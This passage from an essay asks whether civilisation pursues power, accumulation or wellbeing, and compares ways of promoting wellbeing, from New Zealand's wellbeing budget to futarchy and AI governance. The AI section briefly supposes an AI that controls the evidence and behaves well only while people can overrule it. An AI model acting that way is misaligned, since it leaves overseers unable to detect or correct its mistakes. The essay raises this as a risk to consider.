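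The databank may also be unreliable. In 2021 the journal *Nature* retracted a Seshat paper on religion, after critics showed that it had treated missing records of moralising gods as evidence that people had no such gods. When specialists rechecked the religious data for twelve Chinese societies, they agreed with fewer than a third of the entries. Seshat's records of swords and horses are probably more reliable than its records of beliefs, but few studies use data from other sources. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which rely on Seshat.

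*State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, by Christopher Opie and Quentin Atkinson, uses different data from the Seshat study, and its results partly differ. It reconstructs how societies changed by placing them on a family tree of languages. Opie and Atkinson found that growing grain probably helped states to form, whereas intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. Grain is easy to tax because it ripens above ground at a predictable time and keeps well. In the Seshat study, grain made no clear difference.

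Even if war did make states larger, it doesn't follow that civilisation aims at war or at large states. Turchin and colleagues suggest that roads and markets may help hold large states together once they exist. If so, serving people could be one of a state's functions even if war created it.

### When competition decides

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks when competition would determine the world's direction. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might still turn out well and include plenty of competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

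Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. States could agree to ban them without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what the others did. The sea gave Tokugawa Japan some protection of this last kind until steamships made invasion easier.

If competition is bound to win when none of these conditions holds, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three conditions failing. Suppose someone thinks each condition has an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least one in eight. Assadi doesn't argue for a particular figure, but he says people need to be very confident about at least one condition before they dismiss the possibility.

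He also explains why competition can seem weak today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which he thinks loses them money and lives, but no rival has overtaken them because of it. People in rich countries live far above subsistence and can afford some expensive choices. Technology also changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate bad institutions before circumstances change again. If growth and invention slow down, these protections from competition may disappear.

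### Accumulation

Marx thought that the growth of capital drove capitalist society. In *Capital* (1867) he compares a weaver who sells linen to buy a Bible with a merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. The weaver's exchange is complete once he has the Bible. The merchant ends with money, as he began, and has the same reason as before to turn it into more. Marx calls value that grows in this way an "automatic subject".

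Marx relies on competition as the mechanism, although the phrase makes value sound like a person. A mill owner who spends his profits on a country house will eventually have older machines than a rival who reinvests, and the rival can then charge less. At a return of 10 per cent a year, someone who reinvests everything doubles his capital in a little over seven years. Competition therefore gives even owners who would rather stop reinvesting a reason to continue.

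This describes firms' behaviour well, but most people who earn wages resemble the weaver, since they work to buy things they want. Marx himself describes how Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours in 1847, against strong opposition from mill owners. A society in which only accumulation mattered would not have passed that law.

Nate Hagens, an American writer on energy, describes the world economy in *Economics for the Future* (2020) as an "energy hungry" superorganism. People seek the feelings that helped their ancestors survive, and in modern economies they do this mostly by earning and spending money. Nearly everything they buy takes energy to make, so billions of separate purchases add up to an unplanned global search for fuel.

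Energy use does quite well on the feedback test. It fell worldwide in 2009 and in 2020, and each time it passed its earlier level within two years. When oil became expensive in the 1970s, France built nuclear power stations, Britain drilled in the North Sea, and other countries burned more coal. They reached the same result by different means, as Nagel's test requires.

People need energy for almost everything they value, so energy may look like a goal when it is only a means, as income could in MacDermott and colleagues' theorem. To tell whether it is more than a means, we should look at places where people can live well with less of it. Britain uses about a quarter less energy than it did in the early 2000s, although its economy has grown. Part of the fall is misleading, because Britain now imports goods it used to make, but more efficient boilers, cars and light bulbs account for much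 of the rest. If energy were a goal in itself for the British economy, the energy saved by this equipment would have gone to another use.

### Cultural survival

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that selection once kept cultures well adapted but no longer does. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with a podcaster called Ivan, he explains that some habits, such as how to bake bread, can vary between households, so people can copy whatever works. Others, such as the rules of marriage, cover a whole society. Selection can improve these only if there are many societies and the ones with better rules outlast the rest.

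Hanson says the conditions for this were good in 1700. Most people belonged to one of several hundred thousand peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. They lived close to starvation, so a village with a harmful marriage custom would shrink until its neighbours absorbed it. The world also changed slowly, with the economy doubling roughly every thousand years.

Since then, he argues, governments have merged the villages into a few hundred national cultures, whose elites have become very alike. Peace and wealth keep badly adapted cultures going, the economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists change customs for reasons unrelated to survival. He sees falling birth rates as the main symptom. He expects that the population will eventually shrink, innovation will stop, and the descendants of groups with many children, such as the Amish, will replace everyone else.

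The interviewer's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, doubts the claim about innovation most. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks universities and laboratories have made invention depend less on the number of people. AI could also do the work of the missing inventors. Hanson accepts this but doubts that cheap human-level AI will arrive within 50 to 100 years, a view the essay calls "quite pessimistic".

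Selection among cultures may also have been weaker in the past than Hanson suggests. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Peter Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out and others replaced them. At those rates, a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. That might be fast enough in a world that hardly changed, but it would leave many bad customs in place for centuries.

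Even if Hanson is right about the past, the old process favoured survival rather than wellbeing. A village that married off its girls at fourteen might have had more children than its neighbours and taken over their land, while its women led worse lives.

### Where the goals predict different things

Farming is the clearest case against wellbeing as civilisation's goal. Early farmers seem to have been sicker than the foragers before them, but farming spread to most of the world. Competition explains this well, because farmers got more food from the same land and could outnumber foragers in a fight. *Spread of the cycles* reports an estimate that farming states had three times the population density of farmed regions without states. Ancient DNA shows that in much of Europe farming spread mostly because farmers from Anatolia moved in, rather than because local hunters took it up. On some Baltic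 coasts, where fish and seals were plentiful, people kept living mainly by hunting and fishing for about a thousand years while farmers lived nearby.

Someone who thinks civilisation's goal is wellbeing can say that each step helped a hungry family and that nobody could foresee the result. This is probably true, but it makes wellbeing the aim of the families, not of the process.

The spread of nuclear weapons also partly fits an explanation based on competition. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and Pakistan tested its own within weeks of India's tests in 1998. Assadi notes that a collective action problem prevents disarmament, since each state is afraid to disarm first. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have the bomb by 1975, and only nine have it today. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990.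 The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

Power can explain some of this restraint, because Germany and Japan rely on American protection and South Africa's rulers felt less threatened by 1990. It is also unclear what the wellbeing hypothesis predicts, because nuclear weapons may have done people more good than harm so far if they have prevented a third world war. The case favours the power hypothesis, but less clearly than farming does.

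Falling birth rates are hard to explain if civilisation's goal is power. A country needs children to become its future soldiers, workers and taxpayers, but the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two. South Korea is an especially good test because it faces a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons. Its government has spent well over $200 billion trying to raise the birth rate, but in 2023 the rate was only 0.72 children per woman. Its armed forces have shrunk from nearly 700,000 in the early 2000s to about 450,000.

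Wellbeing predicts the direction of this change better, since many women gained schooling, contraception and a choice they had lacked. It doesn't explain the whole fall, because people in rich countries typically say they want about two children and have fewer. High rents and long working hours seem to stop many of them. Hanson could also be right in the long run. The number of Amish people in North America has more than doubled since 2000, and if their birth rate stays high and their children stay in the community, selection will eventually push birth rates back up.

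The fall in working hours is the best evidence that wellbeing is the goal. Germans worked around 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work fewer than 1,400 today. Accumulation can explain the first part of the fall, because exhausted people produce little. The economist John Pencavel re-examined records of British munitions workers in the First World War and found that they made hardly more in 70 hours a week than in 56. But accumulation doesn't explain why German metalworkers went on strike for a 35-hour week in 1984. They wanted more free time, and their union was strong enough to make employers eventually give way.

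Americans also worked around 3,000 hours a year in 1870, but they still work about 1,800, and the figure has barely changed since 1980. Some may prefer the money, while others may work long hours because their colleagues do and would work less if everyone else did too. Accumulation fits this second group better than wellbeing does.

| Case | Prediction if wellbeing is the goal | Prediction from a rival | What happened | Better prediction |
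|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of farming | Foragers avoid it where it makes them sicker | Power: farmers displace foragers | Farming spread to most of the world | Power |
| Nuclear weapons | Unclear, because deterrence may prevent wars | Power: rivals copy each other | Nine states have them, and stockpiles have shrunk | Power, in part |
| Falling birth rates | Families shrink to the size people want | Power and cultural survival: families stay large | Families shrank, often below that size | Wellbeing, in part |
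| Shorter working hours | Hours fall as people get richer | Accumulation: hours fall only until output suffers | Hours kept falling in Germany and stalled in the US | Wellbeing in Germany, perhaps accumulation in the US |
| Longer lives since 1800 | Lives get longer | Power and accumulation: the same, because healthy people work and fight better | Life expectancy more than doubled | None |
| Schooling for all | Schools spread | Power and accumulation: the same, because educated people work and fight better | Schools spread almost everywhere | None |

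Some impressive changes, such as schooling, provide little evidence for one of these goals over another. Parents, employers and generals all had reasons to support schools, and Prussia reformed its schools after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. Control isn't in the table because it fits every row. People can use a farm, a bomb, a small family or a free afternoon to control something, so none of these cases is evidence for or against control as the goal.

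### Several tendencies and no overall goal

No single goal predicts every row, which suggests that civilisation may have several local tendencies and no overall goal. Firms tend to accumulate, threatened states tend to arm, and people with money and votes tend to get more of what they want. The result in a particular place depends on which tendency is strongest there.

This view could explain anything, like Freud's pair of opposing drives, unless we say in advance when each tendency should win. Assadi's conditions give a starting point. Competition should matter most when a group faces strong rivals and has neither a safe defence nor an agreement with them. Wellbeing should do better when people are safe, have more than they need to survive, and can vote, strike or leave. The table roughly fits these predictions. Stone Age foragers had little protection from the farmers who took their land,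 while German metalworkers had NATO, savings and a union.

A recent Danish decision also fits the theory. Danes work some of the shortest hours in the world, and until 2023 one of their public holidays was Great Prayer Day. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government proposed to abolish the holiday and use the extra tax revenue to help pay for defence. Polls showed that most Danes opposed this, but parliament passed it. If the threat fades and Danes don't get the day back or take the time off in some other way, that will count against the theory, especially since this is one of its easier tests.

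It is simpler to treat these as several tendencies, and to study what makes each of them stronger, than to combine them into one goal made up of, say, 40 per cent power, 30 per cent growth and 30 per cent wellbeing. A person who wants both a career and a family can notice that the two conflict and decide how much each matters, but nobody does this for civilisation. The percentages would also have to change from one century and country to the next to fit the historical record. If we may change them whenever a prediction turns out wrong, we can't use the goal to predict anything.

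## Choosing means once wellbeing is taken as the goal

Even if someone showed that civilisation had a single overall goal, we would still have to decide whether to promote it, because the discovery alone would give us no reason to. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, so by the looser tests for having a goal, natural selection aims at descendants, but a couple who use contraception aren't making a mistake. Similarly, if civilisation's goal turned out to be burning as much fuel as possible, nobody would have a duty to burn more.

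Some people answer that serving something larger than themselves gives their lives meaning. That can be a good reason for them, but it depends on what the larger thing does, since a decent person would stop serving it if it turned out to be cruel. Members of a group agent can also have a duty to pursue its goals. A doctor who takes a job at a hospital should help run it well because she agreed to, but nobody has made an agreement like that with civilisation.

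Wellbeing matters whether or not civilisation aims at it. A child's toothache is a reason to find a dentist, even if no larger process tends towards healthy teeth. People who want to improve lives can therefore justify their work without showing that civilisation's goal is wellbeing. They still need to know which outcomes existing processes favour, because those processes can make their work harder. A doctor who wants fewer unnecessary operations, for example, will have a harder time in a country that pays hospitals for each operation.

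The next decision is how to pursue wellbeing. People often go wrong here by assuming that everyone who uses the word "wellbeing" wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it. There are five main proposals:

| Means | Who needs to know what | What people must agree on | Who needs power | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to decentralised order | Each person, about their own needs | Rules of property and exchange | Nobody over the whole, but everyone needs something to trade | Output rises while health or life satisfaction falls |
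| Declare a goal and measure it | Officials, about how people are doing and what helps | A list of measures | A government willing to change its budget | The same decisions appear under new labels |
| Change the rules so that self-interest serves the whole | Rule-makers, about who causes which benefits and harms | What counts as a benefit | Rule-makers who gain by making good rules | People profit from doing harm |
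| Vote on a goal and let markets choose policies | Traders, about what each policy would do | One weighted score | A government that follows the prices | The score rises but lives don't improve |
| Hand the task to a superintelligent AI | The AI, about nearly everything | What the AI should aim at | The AI, over everyone | Possibly in no visible way, if the AI controls the evidence |

### Leaving it to decentralised order

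The best argument for leaving wellbeing to decentralised order is that nobody knows enough to steer a whole society. A school cook knows which children leave their fish, and a ministry doesn't. Hayek also valued such an order because people can cooperate in it without agreeing on a purpose. The political scientist Jenna Bednar (2023), in *Governance for Human Social Flourishing*, grants that this freedom is a strength of markets, because people can spend their money on whatever they want and "every heart can sing its own song". But she doubts that what people can buy is always what would make them happy. She also distinguishes choice from agency. A family may choose between ten brands of cereal but have no say in whether the council turns their park into a car park.

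London's air shows how this approach can fail. In December 1952, smoke from coal fires and power stations mixed with fog and covered the city for five days. It killed at least 4,000 people, and later estimates are as high as 12,000. Each household knew its own needs, but none could clear the air by putting out its own fire. In 1956 Parliament passed the Clean Air Act, which let councils restrict smoky fuel. Hayek's point about knowledge is a good reason not to plan what everyone eats, but to restrict smoke, officials needed to know only that it was killing people. They knew because somebody had counted the deaths, so even people who prefer decentralised order have a reason to want good statistics.

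### Declaring a goal and measuring it

In July 2011 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution, proposed by Bhutan, inviting countries to develop better measures of happiness and wellbeing. In 2015 UN members adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals with 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. In 2025 the UN reported that only about 35 per cent of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, and that 18 per cent had slipped below their 2015 level.

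We can judge the goals better by whether they changed what governments did than by whether governments met the targets, because a pandemic interrupted the work. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies and found that the goals had mostly changed how people talked about development. They rarely found new laws or changes in spending.

The UN is now trying to agree on measures to report alongside gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. The Secretary-General appointed an independent expert group in 2025. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (United Nations, 2026), proposes 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the SDGs. The indicators include healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness and the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth.

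The group saw why a single headline number would be useful but couldn't agree on one. If loneliness rises while incomes grow, a reader can't tell from 31 indicators whether the country is better off. One option was to adjust average household income for inequality, and a simple version shows the difficulty. The Gini index measures income inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. Suppose country A has an average income of $24,000 and an index of 0.5, while country B has $18,000 and 0.3. We could multiply each income by one minus the country's index and divide by 0.6, which leaves income unchanged at a reference index of 0.4. A then has $20,000 and B has $21,000, so B is ahead. Someone who cares less about inequality might adjust only half as far, which gives A $22,000 and B $19,500 and puts A ahead. No survey or experiment can show which adjustment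 is right, because the choice depends on how much equality should matter.

The group also found no indicators that give a full picture of how each country affects the others. This is a serious gap if the goal is everyone's wellbeing. A country could clean up its air by moving its dirtiest factories abroad, and its figures would improve even if people elsewhere became ill.

The United Nations (2026) announced in November that Spain and Malaysia would lead the next round of talks, which should end in negotiations over a General Assembly resolution. Governments remain divided over whether to have a single headline index, a few headline numbers, or none.

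In 2015 Wales passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which set seven wellbeing goals for public bodies and created a commissioner to defend the interests of people not yet born. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a new motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The Act may have influenced his decision, but he also gave the road's cost, more than a billion pounds, as one of his reasons. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found good examples of public bodies using the Act but concluded that it wasn't changing the whole system as its supporters had intended.

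### New Zealand's wellbeing budget

New Zealand's government tried to build wellbeing into its yearly spending decisions. Its Treasury defined wellbeing as people leading "fulfilling lives with purpose, balance and meaning to them" (discussed in Reid and Nana, *Not the transformation we were promised*). In the budget speech, the finance minister named poor mental health, child poverty and greenhouse gas emissions among the areas that needed attention (Scoop, *Wellbeing Budget 2019*, 2019). A law passed in 2020 required finance ministers to state their wellbeing objectives and explain how these had guided the budget.

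An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre suggested judging the 2019 budget by "additionality", meaning whether it led ministers to tackle problems they would otherwise have neglected. The government's NZ$1.9 billion for mental health may pass this test. But the spending also had to improve people's lives, and the public broadcaster RNZ (2024) reported that the Auditor-General had found many young people's needs unmet and waits for specialist care getting longer.

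Without the money, the waits might have been even longer. To find out, officials could have compared places that got new services early with similar places that got them later. In the week of the budget, the economist Eric Crampton had warned in *A serious wellbeing approach requires programme evaluation* (2019) that it provided too little for such checks. The government had drawn its policy process as a loop of finding a need, funding a programme and learning from the result, but Crampton pointed out that the loop was still open. In terms of the feedback test, the government could see that people were struggling but not whether its response was helping.

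The effect on the rest of the budget seems to have been small. Derek Gill, a public policy researcher cited in the New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), judged that wellbeing budgeting had made no appreciable difference to major decisions, apart from some very small programmes. According to the same document, the next government's finance minister met the legal requirement in 2024 by listing the government's existing policy goals and declaring that they were "also the Government's wellbeing objectives".

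The Treasury considered tightening the law by defining wellbeing and requiring objectives that voters could check. It recommended repeal instead, partly because stricter rules would give future governments more reason to change them. Most respondents to a 2018 public consultation had supported the requirement, but New Zealand's Parliament removed it through the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* (2026), which took effect on 1 July. A declared goal lasts only as long as the main parties accept it, and wording vague enough for all of them to accept may be too vague to change what any of them does.

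### Changing the rules

In New Zealand, ministers could ignore the wellbeing objectives with few consequences for themselves. *The Self-Organizing Society* (Stewart, 2017) proposes changing a society's rules so that people who care only about themselves end up serving everyone. Its model is the human body, where cells together let a person walk and talk without any one cell having information about the whole person.

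This is possible only if people receive enough of the benefits and harms they cause to others, which Stewart calls "consequence-capture". Suppose a hill farmer could plant trees for $100 and prevent $500 of flood damage, $40 of it on her own land. She would lose $60, so she doesn't plant them, although society as a whole would gain $400. If the town downstream pays her $100, she gains $40 and the town gains $360, so she will plant the trees even if she dislikes the people there.

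A few simple arrangements in nature achieve some of this. Animals can return favours, or help mainly relatives and others likely to cooperate. A group can form a loop in which each helper gets help from some other member. Stewart notes that in all these arrangements some of the benefits go to free riders, who take without giving. He thinks this is why complex cooperation has rarely evolved, although it is very successful once it exists. People therefore need institutions that stop free riders and reward those who contribute.

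One small example is the charge on nitrogen oxides that Sweden introduced in 1992. Large power and heating plants paid for each kilogram they emitted, and the government returned the money to them in proportion to the energy they produced, so cleaner plants gained money at the expense of dirtier ones. Over the next fifteen years, emissions per unit of energy roughly halved.

The charge worked because inspectors could measure what came out of a chimney. Rule-makers have more trouble with qualities such as kindness and trust, which payments and fines can even weaken. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000, six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, apparently because they saw the extra time as something they could buy. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.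 Bednar, drawing on the economist Samuel Bowles, worries that rules appealing only to self-interest can convince people that everyone else is selfish, and so lead them to stop being generous themselves.

The proposal is hardest to apply to the people who make the rules. Stewart wants a society in which politicians wouldn't need courage or good character to govern well, because doing so would be the easiest way to get ahead. But somebody has to set up those incentives first, and powerful people who profit from the present rules will resist. Stewart lists lobbying, financial crises and war as signs that modern societies don't yet work as he proposes.

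Consequence-capture can also serve almost any goal. The eighteenth-century British navy let its crews share the value of captured enemy ships. This effectively aligned the sailors' interests with the state's, but the goal was victory at sea, not wellbeing. The comparison with a body is also limited by Spencer's point that only a society's members, not the society itself, can feel. A healthy body sheds millions of skin cells a day without anyone suffering, but rules that made people serve "the whole" as well as cells do could make every one of them miserable.

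### Voting on goals and betting on policies

Robin Hanson proposes a form of government he calls futarchy, which separates the choice of goals from the choice of policies. Voters or their representatives decide how to measure success, and people who bet on the results decide which policies would achieve it.

Suppose voters choose a measure of wellbeing that runs from 0 to 100, and someone proposes free bus travel. Traders in one market bet on what the score will be in five years if buses become free, and traders in another bet on what it will be if they don't. If the prices imply scores of 63 and 61 respectively, the government makes the buses free, and the organisers cancel the bets in the second market. Traders can profit from knowing something about buses, but tend to lose money if they only have strong opinions.

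Markets like these can forecast well. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied betting markets inside Google, Ford and a third company, and found that they predicted things such as sales better than the companies' own experts. But a government needs to know what a policy would cause, which is harder. If governments usually make buses free only when the economy is strong, then free buses are a sign of a strong economy, and traders may expect a higher score with free buses even if the policy does nothing to raise it.

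In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson suggests giving about 30 per cent of the weight to a distant goal that people could treat as sacred, such as the date when a million people live in space, or when medicine makes people immortal. The rest would go to ordinary things like peace, income and leisure. He chose the distant goals because a declining civilisation couldn't reach them. He told Ivan that "preserve nature" wouldn't work, because people could preserve nature while declining. He also thinks people are proud to make sacrifices for a sacred goal and ashamed to give it up.

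The weight would strongly affect policy. If one law raised the ordinary score by 2 points and another raised the space score by 5, the first would add 1.4 to the total and the second 1.5. The government would choose the second, even though it would do nothing for anyone's life today. That choice could still be right if it kept civilisation going for billions of future people. But a settlement in space is only a proxy for a healthy civilisation, and a harsh regime could reach the target by sending people there against their will.

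Hanson himself thinks even the best experts have little idea how a government could change a culture, so he would start with companies. Employees and investors would bet on how a firm's culture, policies and share price affect one another. He says that firms last less than twenty years on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and drop out mostly because their cultures go bad. A reader replied that firms reach the index partly by luck, which tends not to last. A fair trial would therefore compare firms that used the betting markets with similar firms that didn't.

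Such a government would also need a great deal of power over people's habits. Hanson told Ivan that it might tax some behaviour for cultural reasons or make people watch certain films, and that many Westerners would resent this. People could add goals such as protecting open debate, but Hanson is wary of adding them because each one makes it harder to prevent a collapse.

If the forecasts were bad, traders would lose money and the error would become clear, at least for outcomes a few years away. But with a goal such as a million people in space, everyone betting today might die before the outcome is known. A government could also fake success, because the bets depend on official figures. From 2007 Argentina's government published inflation rates far below most independent estimates. In a futarchy, such fraud would corrupt every decision that relied on the figures.

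### Handing the task to an AI

An AI far more capable than people might know enough to steer a society, which would remove the usual objection to central planning, but it would still need a goal. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) argues that any such AI should follow the "will of humanity" (the futures that humanity would choose if it could), because any other goal might stop people from having the future they want. The paper doesn't recommend building such an AI.

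*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) objects that humanity has no consistent set of aims for an AI to adopt, citing wars and trade disputes. But Harsanyi's weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing can be consistent even when people are fighting each other. Somebody would still have to choose the weights, and if the AI chose them, it would be deciding a question that people had never agreed on.

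An AI could also look after people very well by a standard they don't share. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. The humans could do what they think is good for the ants, or they could do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. Conitzer says people usually mean the second when they talk about aligning AI with humanity. Both approaches have risks. A caretaker with its own theory of wellbeing might put everyone in an experience machine, while one that kept strictly to people's present ideas might never mention a cure they hadn't thought of.

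Growiec, who thinks humanity seeks control, believes that handing control to an AI would conflict with what humanity wants. That objection doesn't apply to every transfer of control, since people willingly give control to surgeons and pilots. But a patient can refuse the next operation, and an airline can dismiss a pilot. If people couldn't take control back from an AI, they might be unable to correct a mistake, or even to notice it if the AI also ran the surveys and wrote the news. Starting with small tasks that people can take back, such as scheduling hospital appointments, would help. It wouldn't prove that an AI could safely be given permanent control, because the AI might behave well only while people could still overrule it.

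*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a less drastic role for AI, in which many different people and organisations would use it for their own versions of a good life. The paper doesn't assume that human flourishing has one consistent endpoint that an AI could work out and pursue. This approach needs much less agreement, but it doesn't solve problems like the one on Pigou's roads.

### Telling disputes about facts from disputes about wellbeing

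People on both sides of New Zealand's repeal said they favoured wellbeing. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, argued in the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) that a strong economy and better public services advance wellbeing. NZCCSS (2025), a council of Christian social services, wanted to keep the reporting rules and quoted the Treasury's earlier view that wellbeing analysis is "economics done well". Taken at face value, this is a dispute about facts, and researchers could study whether governments that report on wellbeing make better decisions than similar governments that don't.

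But the two sides might also mean different things by wellbeing. We can test this by asking whether they would still disagree if they accepted the same forecasts. Bednar mentions a highway that looks like a good investment until we notice that it cuts a community in two. Suppose everyone accepts that the road would save 20,000 drivers ten minutes a day and raise incomes by 1 per cent, but that a thousand residents would lose touch with their neighbours. If accepting these figures ends the argument, it was about facts. If some people still say that belonging matters more than money, they disagree about what makes a life go well. Others may agree about that but disagree about whether a small gain for many drivers can justify a large loss for a few residents.

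These disputes need different methods. Trials, statistics and betting markets can help with the forecasts, but they can't show how much belonging is worth. Bednar thinks there are "ten thousand ways to live a meaningful life", and concludes that communities should make many of these decisions locally. This makes sense for a library or a park, but it works badly for a power station whose smoke drifts into the next town, because the people there don't get a vote.

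A society can also combine these means. A city could leave bread to the market, charge factories for smoke, survey its residents about loneliness and let people bet on whether a new bus route will help. If people disagree about wellbeing and aren't sure what will improve it, they have good reason to prefer means they can reverse. New Zealand, for example, dropped its wellbeing rules with a single Act of Parliament and could restore them the same way.
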